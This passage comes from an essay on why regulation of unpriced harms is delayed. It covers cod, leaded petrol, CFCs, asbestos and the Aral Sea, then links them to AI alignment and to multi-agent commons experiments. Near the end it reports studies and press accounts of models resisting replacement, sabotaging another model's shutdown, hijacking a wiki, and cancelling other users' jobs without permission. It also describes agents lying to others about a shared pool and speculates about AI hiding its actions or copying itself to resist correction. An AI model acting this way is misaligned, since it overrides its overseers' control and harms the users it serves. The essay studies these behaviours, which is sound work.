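| Northern cod | 1986 | 1977 | 1992 | 6 | Partly recovered |
| Air near Mexican battery recyclers | 2009 | Before 2009 | 2015, if it worked | 6 | Unknown |

Several of these dates are debatable. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, put the first credible climate warning in 1897, but Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who had calculated the warming a year earlier, expected it to be pleasant. The delay is 47 years if counted from 1979, when a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C. Londoners had complained about coal smoke for centuries before Rollo Russell counted the dead in 1880. The Thames row starts with a cholera epidemic, the sulphur row with Gene Likens's report of acid rain in New England, and the Mexican row with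 the jump in battery imports. For lead, Needleman and Gee found a warning earlier than the 1925 hearing. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air over busy streets.

Even a short delay can do serious damage, because goods run out and recover at different speeds. Canada closed the cod fishery only six years after the dispute over the 1986 stock estimates, but by then the spawning stock had almost disappeared. The lead rule came after 51 years, but Americans' blood lead then fell by more than a third within a few years.

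### Six explanations

Visibility alone does not explain how quickly governments acted. They responded much faster to the thinning of the ozone layer, which nobody could see, than to London's smoke. Invisibility does help to explain the delay over lead.

The victims' power only partly explains how long protection took. It made a difference in 1858, when the river stank outside Parliament's windows. But protection from smoke and car exhaust was slow even though members of Parliament breathed the smoke and the exhaust reached rich children as well as poor ones. People can use their influence only if they know they are being harmed, and no parent could tell whether lead had lowered a child's IQ by five points. The victims' lack of power better explains what happened in Mexico, where the clearest harm was in hospitals that mainly serve poorer families.

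Cheap substitutes helped control CFCs and sulphur, and the lack of one delayed smoke control while gas heating cost twice as much as coal. Lead is harder to explain this way, because alcohol could also stop engine knock in 1921, though people disagreed about its price. Substitutes may also be expensive because the original product is unregulated, as happened with CFCs. Gee (2012), in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards*, argues that the price of asbestos held back its replacements because it left out the harm asbestos did.

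In most of the cases in the table, protection took longer when there were more polluters. Millions of households burned coal and nearly everyone emits carbon dioxide, while a handful of companies made CFCs. Lead is an exception. A single company, Ethyl, dominated the sale of lead additives in the United States, which made it easy to regulate in principle. But Ethyl also had enough at stake to pay for decades of research and fight EPA in court, which a million London households could not have organized to do.

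Having one authority in charge was neither enough nor necessary. Parliament could have banned household smoke at any time in the century before 1956, and most of the cod disappeared under Canadian management. No government had authority over the ozone layer, and the treaty protecting it relied on trade penalties instead.

Sudden disasters came shortly before the sewers, the Clean Air Act and the ozone treaty. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress took only a year to require tanker escorts and double hulls. But the refinery deaths of 1924 led to a hearing and then to official approval of leaded petrol. Congress passed the sulphur law without any comparable disaster, and in the cod fishery the disaster was the loss of the cod. Disasters seem most likely to bring protection when somebody already has a remedy. Bazalgette had drawn up his sewers two years before the Great Stink, and Alaska's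 shippers had already used escort tugs before the spill.

Each explanation fails in at least one case. Combining them doesn't resolve the problem, because six yes-or-no explanations give 64 possible combinations, and with only eight cases, almost any account can be made to fit. Income also explains little, since Britain and the United States were among the richest countries in the world throughout their delays.

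Protection often came after a powerful group acquired its own reason to want it, a pattern worth testing on other cases. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl and then needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and some Conservatives wanted Britain to burn less coal. In the cod fishery, no such group wanted a smaller quota until hardly any fish were left.

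### Delay across many other hazards

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, commissioned two large collections of case studies on this question. For the first, from 2001, it asked experts on 14 hazards when the first credible warning came and what regulators then did. Regulators usually acted years or decades after the warning, and sometimes more than a century after, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*. In many cases adequate information existed long before regulators acted, but it didn't reach the people in charge or they discounted it.

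Asbestos is the longest well-documented example. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the sharp, glass-like particles in the dust and the injuries they caused. In 1906 a doctor assured a government inquiry that disease was less likely because factories now took considerable trouble over the dust. In 1967 *The Lancet* still called the idea of outlawing asbestos "ludicrous". The Netherlands banned it in 1993. Gee cites an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965 would have prevented 34,000 of the 56,000 asbestos deaths expected there between 1969 and 2030. The other 22,000 people would still have died, mostly from dust they had breathed before then, because these cancers take decades to appear.

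The second collection includes the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, where the chemical company Chisso discharged its waste into a bay and people ate the fish. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) recounts that officials identified the disease in 1956 and traced it to the factory, but did not stop the discharge or ban the fish. The government accepted that methylmercury was the cause in 1968, after Chisso had stopped using the process that produced it and the admission no longer threatened production.

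Governments also delayed research that could have settled whether there was a risk. British vets identified mad cow disease in 1986, and the government's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Nobody began a study to check this until 1989, and the study found that cows did pass it on. Meanwhile, ministers kept citing the absence of evidence. The way research money is spent makes such gaps likely. Only about 1% of EU public research money for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying their hazards, and about half of the articles on chemicals in the main environmental journals covered just ten familiar substances, including lead and mercury.

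The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* blames delay on short political horizons, powerful interests and scientists' reluctance to accept a cause without very strong evidence. It adds that companies that have built expensive plants want to recover their money before being made to change. They may also alter a product while researchers study the old version, then describe the new one as safe.

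The Agency's editors and advisers chose these hazards, and most are cases in which people raised an alarm and nobody acted. A danger that officials dealt with in two years was unlikely to be included. The collections are therefore good evidence of how long delays can last and what causes them, but not of how long delays last on average.

### Warnings that were wrong

Every warning in the table turned out to be broadly right, perhaps because people remember true warnings and forget false ones. If so, the table makes the officials who waited look more foolish than they were. While preparing the first collection, the Agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but got none they could use.

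For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their verdicts come to these totals:

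| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Still uncertain | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms prompted a 1976 American plan to vaccinate everybody against a swine flu that never spread, warning labels on saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force. Critics had also listed acid rain, ozone loss and global warming as false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner classified all three as real.

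Only 32 of the 88 cases had a clear verdict of real or false, and four of those 32 warnings, or 12.5%, were false. Dividing the four by all 88 would give less than 5%, but most of those cases had no clear verdict. If all the uncertain cases also proved false, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study was too ready to call a risk real. For example, it treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. The definition also leaves out false alarms on which no regulator acted, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led some British parents to refuse the vaccine.

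A list compiled before the answers were known gives a fairer test. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a book on public controversies over technology, and Allan Mazur later checked 31 of its health warnings from 1948 to 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article about Mazur's book, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more often true than those from officials or campaigners, while the amount of press coverage did not predict whether a warning was true. Judged by its source, Molina and Rowland's article on CFCs would have seemed credible, but Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned about pesticides, would have seemed less so because she was writing as a journalist.

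The charge is partly right. About two in five of the warnings on Lawless's list were wrong, and a regulator in 1925 could not have known whether Yandell Henderson's was one of them. But a warning can be worth acting on without being certain. The EPA estimated in 1985 that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead from petrol would be 13 times the cost, so the rule would have been worth having even with only a one in twelve chance that lead was harmful.

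The European Environment Agency makes the related argument that a government can withdraw a needless precaution but cannot undo some kinds of harm. This is usually true, though the swine flu vaccine killed some people before the campaign ended.

### Goods that protection reached too late

A more serious bias is that the table includes only goods whose decline somebody noticed, and in most cases enough of the good survived for people to defend it. Commercial hunting has destroyed some goods before people could defend them.

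The great auk was a flightless seabird that bred on a few rocky islands in the North Atlantic, including Funk Island, off Newfoundland. Sailors had long eaten the birds, and in the 18th century crews began killing them for feathers to stuff bedding. The authorities in St John's banned killing them for feathers in 1775. Ten years later the trader George Cartwright wrote that crews were still spending whole summers on the island killing auks, and warned that hardly any would be left. The Funk Island colony was gone by about 1800.

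Collectors paid more for an auk specimen as the bird got rarer, so scarcity didn't save it, though it would have in the standard model of a fishery. In 1844, on the Icelandic island of Eldey, hunters killed the last known breeding pair for a dealer. That was 59 years after Cartwright's warning, only slightly longer than the delay in the lead case.

The passenger pigeon had the opposite problem, because North America had billions of them and people could not imagine losing so many. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio Senate considered a bill to protect the bird and concluded that it "needs no protection". Professional hunters then used the telegraph to find nesting colonies and the railways to ship the meat to cities, while farmers and loggers cleared the forests where the birds fed. Several states passed laws that hunters mostly ignored. By 1900, when Congress banned interstate trade in illegally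 killed game, almost no wild pigeons were left, and the last captive one died in 1914.

Six of the eight cases in the table have a rule that clearly reduced the harm, but the selection effect makes that share a poor estimate of how often societies protect the values their prices omit. Suppose 100 unpriced goods come under threat, and societies save 30 and lose 70. Historians write about 27 of the 30, because saving them took campaigns and laws, but only 14 of the 70, because hardly anybody noticed the loss of the other 56. Someone who read all 41 histories would find a success rate of 66%, more than twice the true rate of 30%.

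The table could also understate how often societies protect such goods. If they had saved another 200 so early that nobody wrote a book about them, the true rate would be 77%. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing. The table therefore supports a narrower claim, that people often protect an omitted value once they notice the loss, if enough of the value remains. It gives almost no evidence about values whose loss nobody has noticed, and there may be many. Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated in 2011 that scientists had yet to describe 86% of the world's species, so some have probably died out without anyone knowing they existed.

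The ozone case could easily have gone much worse. Before 1974 nobody knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and the European Environment Agency calls the discovery of the Antarctic hole essentially serendipitous, because it came from research done for other purposes. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought its use would have caused a catastrophic worldwide, year-round ozone hole by the 1970s, before scientists understood the cause.

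## Failed objective or conflict between people?

Ozone depletion and the collapse of cod stocks were unintended. One interpretation is that they happened because markets optimize an objective with a missing term. Another is that markets have no objective, and the damage came from different people pursuing their own interests. The difference matters for AI because the remedy for a missing term is a better objective, while a conflict between people needs institutions that can settle it.

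### An argument on LessWrong

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, defended the missing-term reading on the online forum LessWrong. He wrote that some bad results of markets can be thought of as missing terms in the function that markets optimize. He wanted to work out methodically whether and how to add the missing incentives, rather than abolish markets. He also warned that taxes, subsidies and product labels can backfire when people satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose, and he thought this closely resembled failures in AI.

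Another commenter replied that a market is a group of people making voluntary trades for their own reasons, with no source code in which anybody could set or change an objective. When the result is bad, no designer has chosen the wrong goal. People who each pursue their own interests often can't reach a Pareto efficient outcome.

Economic theory gives Eckersley more support than this reply suggests. In standard models, complete and competitive markets reach the same outcome as a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Prices guide people to that outcome even though nobody has written the sum down. Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney (2020), in *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis*, describe how Kenneth Arrow extended this idea to smoke in 1969. He imagined a market in which a steel producer sells smoke reduction and each neighbour pays a personal price for it. If every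 external effect had such a market, the outcome would again be Pareto efficient, so the problem with smoke looks like a missing price.

The essay *A market is a neural network* extends the comparison to how firms learn what to produce more of. They learn it from money that flows from consumers back through firms to their suppliers, much as training a neural network sends corrections back through its layers. But the essay leaves open whether satisfying consumer demand maximizes any well-defined function.

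The conflict reading is older. In lectures published in 1833, which Fleurbaey and colleagues quote, William Forster Lloyd imagined two people sharing a purse. Each spends a guinea as readily as he would spend half a guinea of his own, because the other bears half the loss. If 100 people share the purse, the spender loses about a hundredth of each guinea he spends. The purse will soon be empty even if all 100 value the money and see exactly what is happening.

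The example fishery is hard to describe as an optimizer whose objective leaves something out. Such an optimizer still gets more of what its objective includes, as when the production of goods rose at every step while clean air disappeared. Under open access, the fleet catches less than it could have and makes no profit, even though everyone wanted fish and profit.

### Whose goals the system serves

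Korinek and Balwit (2022) make a similar distinction for AI in *Aligned with Whom*. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, even if this harms other people. It has social alignment if it also takes into account everyone else it affects.

In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. But the program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and repeats the bias in the data. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program does not do what Ted wants.

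In another example, Mark builds a feed that maximizes how much people use a social network. He learns that it is making politics much more polarized but doesn't change the feed. The feed does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment, and the polarization is an externality.

Korinek and Balwit also give a version in which Mark is dismayed by the polarization. They count this as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In both versions the feed's objective leaves out polarization, and the code and the damage could be identical, so nobody could tell the two failures apart by inspecting the feed. The difference is whether Mark wants the objective to account for polarization.

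### One owner for everything

Fleurbaey and colleagues list merger among the ways to deal with an externality, and a hypothetical merger can help separate the two readings. One fully informed owner takes over the polluters and their victims and collects all their gains and losses, but keeps the polluters' target, such as profit. If the harm disappears, it came from a conflict or a lack of information, but if it continues, the target itself was incomplete.

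Most of the harm to the cod would disappear under a sole owner who plans ahead, because such an owner keeps far more fish in the sea than a fleet under open access. Canada was close to being that owner after 1977. This removed much of the conflict, but the government was still badly informed about the stock.

Leaded petrol is a similar case. By the EPA's 1985 figures, removing most of the remaining lead would have saved car owners more on maintenance alone than it cost refiners. A fully informed owner of both the refineries and the cars would have removed it to save money, even if they ignored the harm to children.

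Climate change is partly a conflict between people and partly a failed objective. If all countries merged under one owner, that owner would count all the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, while a single country counts only its own share, so this part of the problem is conflict. But an owner whose target was economic output would still let species die out if their loss didn't reduce output. People who haven't been born can't join the merger either, so their protection depends on how much weight the owner's target gives them, which is very little at a high discount rate.

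The test also assumes that the merged owner can decide what to want. Korinek and Balwit use a similar benchmark, in which society has complete preferences and operates the AI system itself, and they stress that no real society meets it. If one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit suggest aligning AI systems with the choices on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives, which leaves many of the hardest disputes to politics.

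### The Aral Sea

The Soviet Union came closer to having a single owner than any market economy. According to Hill's *Environmental Problems Under Socialism*, the economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that socialism would count all the costs of production and so minimize externalities. If externalities came only from conflict between private owners, his prediction should have held in the Soviet Union.

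The Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia, was the world's fourth largest lake in 1960. It has no outlet, so its size depends on how much water flows in and how much evaporates. Until 1960, its two rivers supplied about 55 cubic kilometres a year, which together with rain almost exactly matched the evaporation. The government then expanded irrigation, mainly for cotton, and by 1981–85 only about 5 cubic kilometres a year reached the sea. Micklin (1988), in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, gives these measurements:

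| Year | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salt (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 68,000 | 1,090 | 10 |
| 1976 | 55,700 | 763 | 14 |
| 1987 | 41,000 | 374 | 27 |

By the early 1980s, 20 of the 24 native fish species had disappeared. The catch had fallen from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to zero, ending a fishery that had reportedly supported 60,000 jobs. The canneries in two former ports, by then well inland, survived on fish brought from the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic. Wind carried an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year from the dry seabed onto the surrounding land. With less water to moderate the climate, the growing season in part of the southern delta shortened by about ten days, and cotton farms there had to switch to rice.

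In parts of the region, more than 110 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year. United Nations University attributed the child deaths partly to poor medical care and partly to the environment, but could not say how many were due to each.

The planners knew that the sea would shrink. In 1939 the head of the Uzbek Communist Party complained that one of the rivers emptied into it "without benefit" while farmland went short of water (*Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). In the 1950s and 1960s, experts calculated that a cubic metre of water was worth far more on a field than in the sea. According to Micklin, they compared the gains from farming with only the tangible economic benefits of the sea, and some thought it both desirable and inevitable that the sea would shrink to a small salty lake.

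The planners were wrong about much of the damage. Some scientists expected a hard crust to form over the salt and stop it from blowing away, and a few optimists suggested farming the seabed. Resources for the Future's *The Disappearing Aral Sea* says planners did not foresee the dust storms, the illness or the harm to agriculture. They ignored the few scientists who gave warnings.

So ignorance explains some of the harm but not the loss of the sea itself, which the planners foresaw and accepted. They kept adding land for cotton well into the 1980s, although the losses were plain by the mid-1960s, according to *Asia's Environments* (2021). In 1975 a commission forecast that the sea's surface would drop to 46.3 metres above sea level by 1990, assuming better irrigation. The improvements never came, and the actual level was 38 metres, according to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea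 a Disaster Area*. The inflow was reportedly close to zero in 1986, which is where an omitted value ends up in the formal model of omitted attributes.

The Aral was an extreme case, but oil and chemical spills were also frequent in Soviet rivers. In *Growth and Environmental Problems of Noncapitalist Nations*, Goldman compared communist and American factory managers and found little evidence that the communist managers had an easier time controlling pollution.

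### Rivals inside the state

A defender of the conflict reading can reply that the Soviet Union was not a single owner. The people who chose cotton were not the people who lost their fishing jobs or breathed the salt. The imagined owner bears every loss, whereas the government in Moscow could leave most of the loss to fishing villages with little power to object. Wheeler (2016), in *Sea changes*, writes that the authorities considered cotton more valuable than the sea or the people living around it. He also cautions that Western accounts often fitted the story into Cold War categories by treating it as one more Soviet crime.

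The state was also divided in other ways. Central Asian officials strongly supported a plan to bring 27 cubic kilometres of water a year from Siberia through a canal about 2,500 kilometres long. Russian writers and some scientists campaigned against it, and Gorbachev's advisers thought it a poor investment. The government cancelled work on the project in 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *Greening of the USSR* argued that a state responsible for both expanding production and limiting the damage it caused could not be expected to control itself. A new environment agency, set up in 1988, soon came under pressure from the rest of the bureaucracy, according to Down To Earth.

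Farms also wasted water. In the early 1980s, crops used only about 60% of what was taken for irrigation. Raising this to 80% would have watered the same land with 30 cubic kilometres less a year, roughly the inflow needed to keep the sea at its 1987 size. The true saving would have been smaller, because some of the wasted water drained back into the rivers. Tarr and Trushin, in *Did the Desire for Cotton Self-Sufficiency Lead to the Aral Sea Environmental Disaster?*, blame weak incentives for farmers and the failure to value water properly. When the government gave irrigated land to family farms in the 1920s, cotton yields in Uzbekistan doubled within two years, but Stalin later forced the families into collective farms.

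These rivalries made the damage worse, but they don't explain why it began. The sea was already drying up when Russian opposition to the canal blocked a possible rescue. Moscow could also settle disputes over water when it wanted to. Water Unites' *Water usage and management in the Soviet Union* describes an arrangement that worked well for the republics but didn't help the sea, in which the upstream republics stored water for their neighbours' summer irrigation and received coal and gas in the winter.

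The Aral Sea shows that pursuing a target can destroy what the target leaves out, even when no private owners are competing. It is weaker evidence that markets fail in the same way, because Soviet planners had written targets for cotton and could have changed them. A cotton quota resembles an AI system's reward function more closely than a market price does. After the Soviet Union broke up, a dam partly restored the northern part of the sea.

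### A better objective or better institutions

If an AI system causes harm because a term is missing from its objective, its designers need to identify the term and add it. That would help Ted and the Mark who regrets the polarization, but it would do nothing about the Mark who knows and doesn't mind. Better direct alignment could even make his feed more harmful, because the feed would hold people's attention more effectively.

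For that kind of conflict, Korinek and Balwit recommend enforcing existing laws and norms on the people who develop and operate AI, and creating new ones for harms that the old ones don't cover. This remedy often overlaps with correcting the AI's objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include bystanders among the people whose values a reward function should reflect, but a company may have no reason to include them without a law or a fine.

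*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came close to running the single-owner test on AI agents. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers gave agents jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. A single agent, Claude Opus 5, serving everybody achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the team achieved 30%, even though the agents could message one another. Merging the agents therefore closed about half of the gap between the team's result and the best possible one. The other half can't be blamed on separate users, because the single agent fell short too.

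Selfishness was not the main problem. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission, and the group usually scored higher when they did.

Paliskara and colleagues added an institution to this setting, a team leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank the jobs by value. Groups of four and eight then did better than the single agent.

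In another setting, agents tried to find urgent appointments for patients at a fully booked clinic, and better instructions were enough. Many agents had offered patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The success rate for Claude Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent serving everyone.

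The users in these tests made requests that left room for compromise, and none of them profited from the group's failure. A company whose revenue depends on a harmful feed has much more reason to resist both a leader and new instructions.

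## Where the precedent fails for advanced AI

In most of the historical cases, people noticed a loss, argued about it for years and then changed the rules. This process may work less well for an advanced AI system, which could act faster than any industry and might eventually depend on people much less. But AI developers can do things that no government can do to a market, such as changing a system's objective directly.

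### Why AI could be harder to correct

Governments that found an effective rule took 6 to 76 years to adopt it. If the use of a harmful AI system doubled every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold during even a six-year delay. Fast damage is easier to notice, though. London's five-day smog led to a law within four years, while lead harmed people gradually and stayed in petrol for decades. A company can also withdraw software in a day, whereas Britain had to replace millions of grates to cut smoke. Speed is most dangerous when nobody notices the harm building up, or when the first failure is too large to recover from.

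Some of the harm from advanced AI could be permanent. Markets have caused permanent losses too, but after the great auk went extinct, people could still pass laws to protect other birds. If an AI system took away people's ability to overrule it, they would lose the means of protecting everything else they value. Most AI failures so far have been much smaller, and developers have usually been able to retrain or withdraw the model. But they can't recall a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are on thousands of other people's computers.

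Factory owners and members of Parliament breathed the same smoke as everybody else. An AI system needs electricity and chips, but it doesn't need clean air or fish. This difference may have little effect on the speed of reform, since Parliament did not act quickly even though its members shared the harm. It matters more for how much damage is possible, because a human economy cannot keep running if it poisons all its workers. The same limit applies to AI systems until machines can build chip factories and repair power lines without people.

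In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments have had to give people some of what they want because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could replace people in these roles, that pressure would weaken even if no AI system tried to seize power. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes an early form of this problem. When a company replaces a worker with software, the government loses payroll tax and may also have to pay unemployment benefits.

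People can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners vote, and politicians work hard to please them. Oil provides a partial test, because a government with enough oil money needs little from its taxpayers. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, while many oil-rich governments without such institutions have stayed authoritarian. This suggests that people can keep their influence if they secure it before the money arrives. However, even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

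A capable AI system might also resist correction more effectively than an industry lobby. Ethyl paid for research and went to court, but an AI system might hide what it was doing or copy itself to other computers. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) cites experiments in which models resisted replacement or sabotaged another model's shutdown. Paliskara and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki in spring 2026. But current AI systems lack an industry's money, legal rights and voting employees, so for now the company that profits from a system is probably a bigger obstacle to regulation than the system itself.

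### The comparison with corporations

Corporations can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner, and many pursue profit at other people's expense. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that the runaway AI feared by technology executives resembles their own companies. Since corporations have not ended human control, one might expect that very capable AI would not end it either.

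The usual objection to comparing corporations with advanced AI is that corporations are made of people. Employees need sleep, disagree with one another, and sometimes quit or talk to outsiders, as a DuPont employee did over dinner with Herbert Needleman. A company can't make a thousand copies of its best engineer, and adding more people helps with some tasks much more than others. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves in a chess game over the internet, and a modern chess program would easily beat either side.

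Human staff are an imperfect safeguard, since Ethyl had them and still sold lead additives for gasoline for decades. The comparison with companies is reassuring about AI systems that are about as capable as a large company and still need human staff, but much less so about systems that need no staff and think much faster than people.

### Why AI could be easier to correct

Nobody can rewrite the objective of a market, but a developer can retrain an AI model and replace every copy it hosts. Sometimes a small change in instructions is enough to change a model's behaviour. Rehm asked AI agents in a simulated fishing community to vote on a law that would expel the voter. When the lake could not feed everyone, 34% approved. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. But such small changes can also make an agent's behaviour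 worse. Developers also cannot read a model's objective directly, so they have to judge from its behaviour whether retraining worked. And they may not want to change a system that serves them well but harms others, which would be a failure of social rather than direct alignment.

AI models also learn many human values that nobody writes into their instructions. Unlike the box-carrying robot, a language model has learned from its training text that people dislike broken vases. This weakens the comparison with prices, which carry no information about goods that nobody can charge for.

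However, knowing what people value is not enough. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) asked models 50 questions about how much they could take from a shared pool without depleting it. GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 correctly, but copies of it destroyed the pool in the first round of a game where one agent could take whatever the others left. In Rehm's voting experiment, agents expressed ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, whichever sentence they had read.

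The third advantage is that a developer can put a model through thousands of trials before releasing it, whereas drivers had been burning leaded petrol for two years when the Surgeon General held his hearing. A test can still miss rare failures, as with the agent that misjudged only one position of the railway switches. Testing a single model also does not show what will happen when many copies compete for the same resource.

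### When AI agents share a resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Cooperate or Collapse* by giving five AI agents a simulated lake to share, stocked with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what the others had taken and discussed it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the limit of 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons a month, they could fish forever, but at 12 tons each they would empty the lake in the third month.

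The researchers tested 15 models in this fishery and in equivalent games about a pasture and a river. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for a full year in 53.3% of runs, while most models used it up within about two months. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

Those models are now old, and five of six models in Borah's main results preserved the resource in every run when all agents had equal power. But GPT-4o also improved from 53.3% to 100%, so the game's design must explain part of the difference. Borah limited how much each agent could take and gave all agents a share of whatever they left in the pool.

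He then made one agent more powerful, following an experiment with human players by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king could lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
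|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only five runs. Across all 11 models, survival fell by an average of 64.9% when one agent had more power. This result is more relevant to advanced AI than the games between equals, because a very capable system might be able to take what it wants without anyone's agreement. GPT-5's results also show that a model's good behaviour among equals is a poor guide to what it will do with more power.

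Scarcity can cause a collapse even when the agents are equal. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a language model a shared energy reserve that renewed itself like the fish in Schaefer's fishery model. They told each agent to maintain its own power supply and did not let them communicate. In 180 runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, the agents preserved the reserve when it could renew itself fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 20% above the fastest rate of renewal, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs with low reasoning effort. More than 90% of the resulting shortfall in supply came in the second half of the run.

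The agents could have avoided this by using less power or contributing more of their daytime surplus. The researchers calculated that even selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each later round at 95% of the one before. The models behaved more like agents that valued it at 90% to 92%. At 95%, power ten rounds ahead is worth 60% as much as power now, but at 90% it is worth only 35%. Discounting the future too heavily also led Anthony Scott's short-sighted fishery owner to overfish. Telling the models to reason longer helped Gemini a great deal but did not help GPT or Grok.

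The result weakens the argument that AI will be careful with whatever it depends on, because these agents needed the reserve and drained it anyway. But the agents were small models that could not make agreements.

In Rehm's study, five agents shared a lake, wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. When there was enough food, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving was 75% with laws and 52.5% without them. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could support only four agents, the share was 2.5% with laws and zero without them.

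Agents often proposed expelling a member but almost always voted against it. In a separate test, an expulsion law won 8% of votes when the ballot named the member, and 55% when the ballot named nobody and the removal would come later. Giving the community a reserve of food raised its success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because the agents shared the food instead of expelling anyone. Ostrom's finding that users can make good rules for themselves may therefore apply to AI agents, but mainly when there is enough for everyone.

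### Larger groups and identical agents

Larger groups have the problem of Lloyd's shared purse. Suppose a contribution to a common fund doubles in value and the group divides it equally. In a group of four, the contributor gets back 50 cents of each dollar, but in a group of 64 only about three cents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies for this game and two others, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was doing better. In groups of four, users got 57% to 91% of the possible gains, depending on the game. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and users got only 4% to 23%.

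The simulated agents were anonymous and could not negotiate, conditions that real companies can often change. But the problem has already occurred outside simulations. Willis and colleagues report that AI crawlers, which download web pages as training data, have overloaded small code-hosting sites and knocked some offline.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes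 and the people 44, because the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided.

Agents can also use too little of a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol averaged six jobs. Giving every agent in a group the same number lowered the average to 5.12, while giving each agent a different number raised it to 7.25. The groups completed too few jobs because their agents were too similar, and making the agents less alike helped.

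Other failures have practical remedies too. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent serving everybody honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team of separate agents did. Agents often placed the order before reading the message that contained the request. The researchers reran the failed cases with Claude Opus 5 and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the cases were rerun without it.

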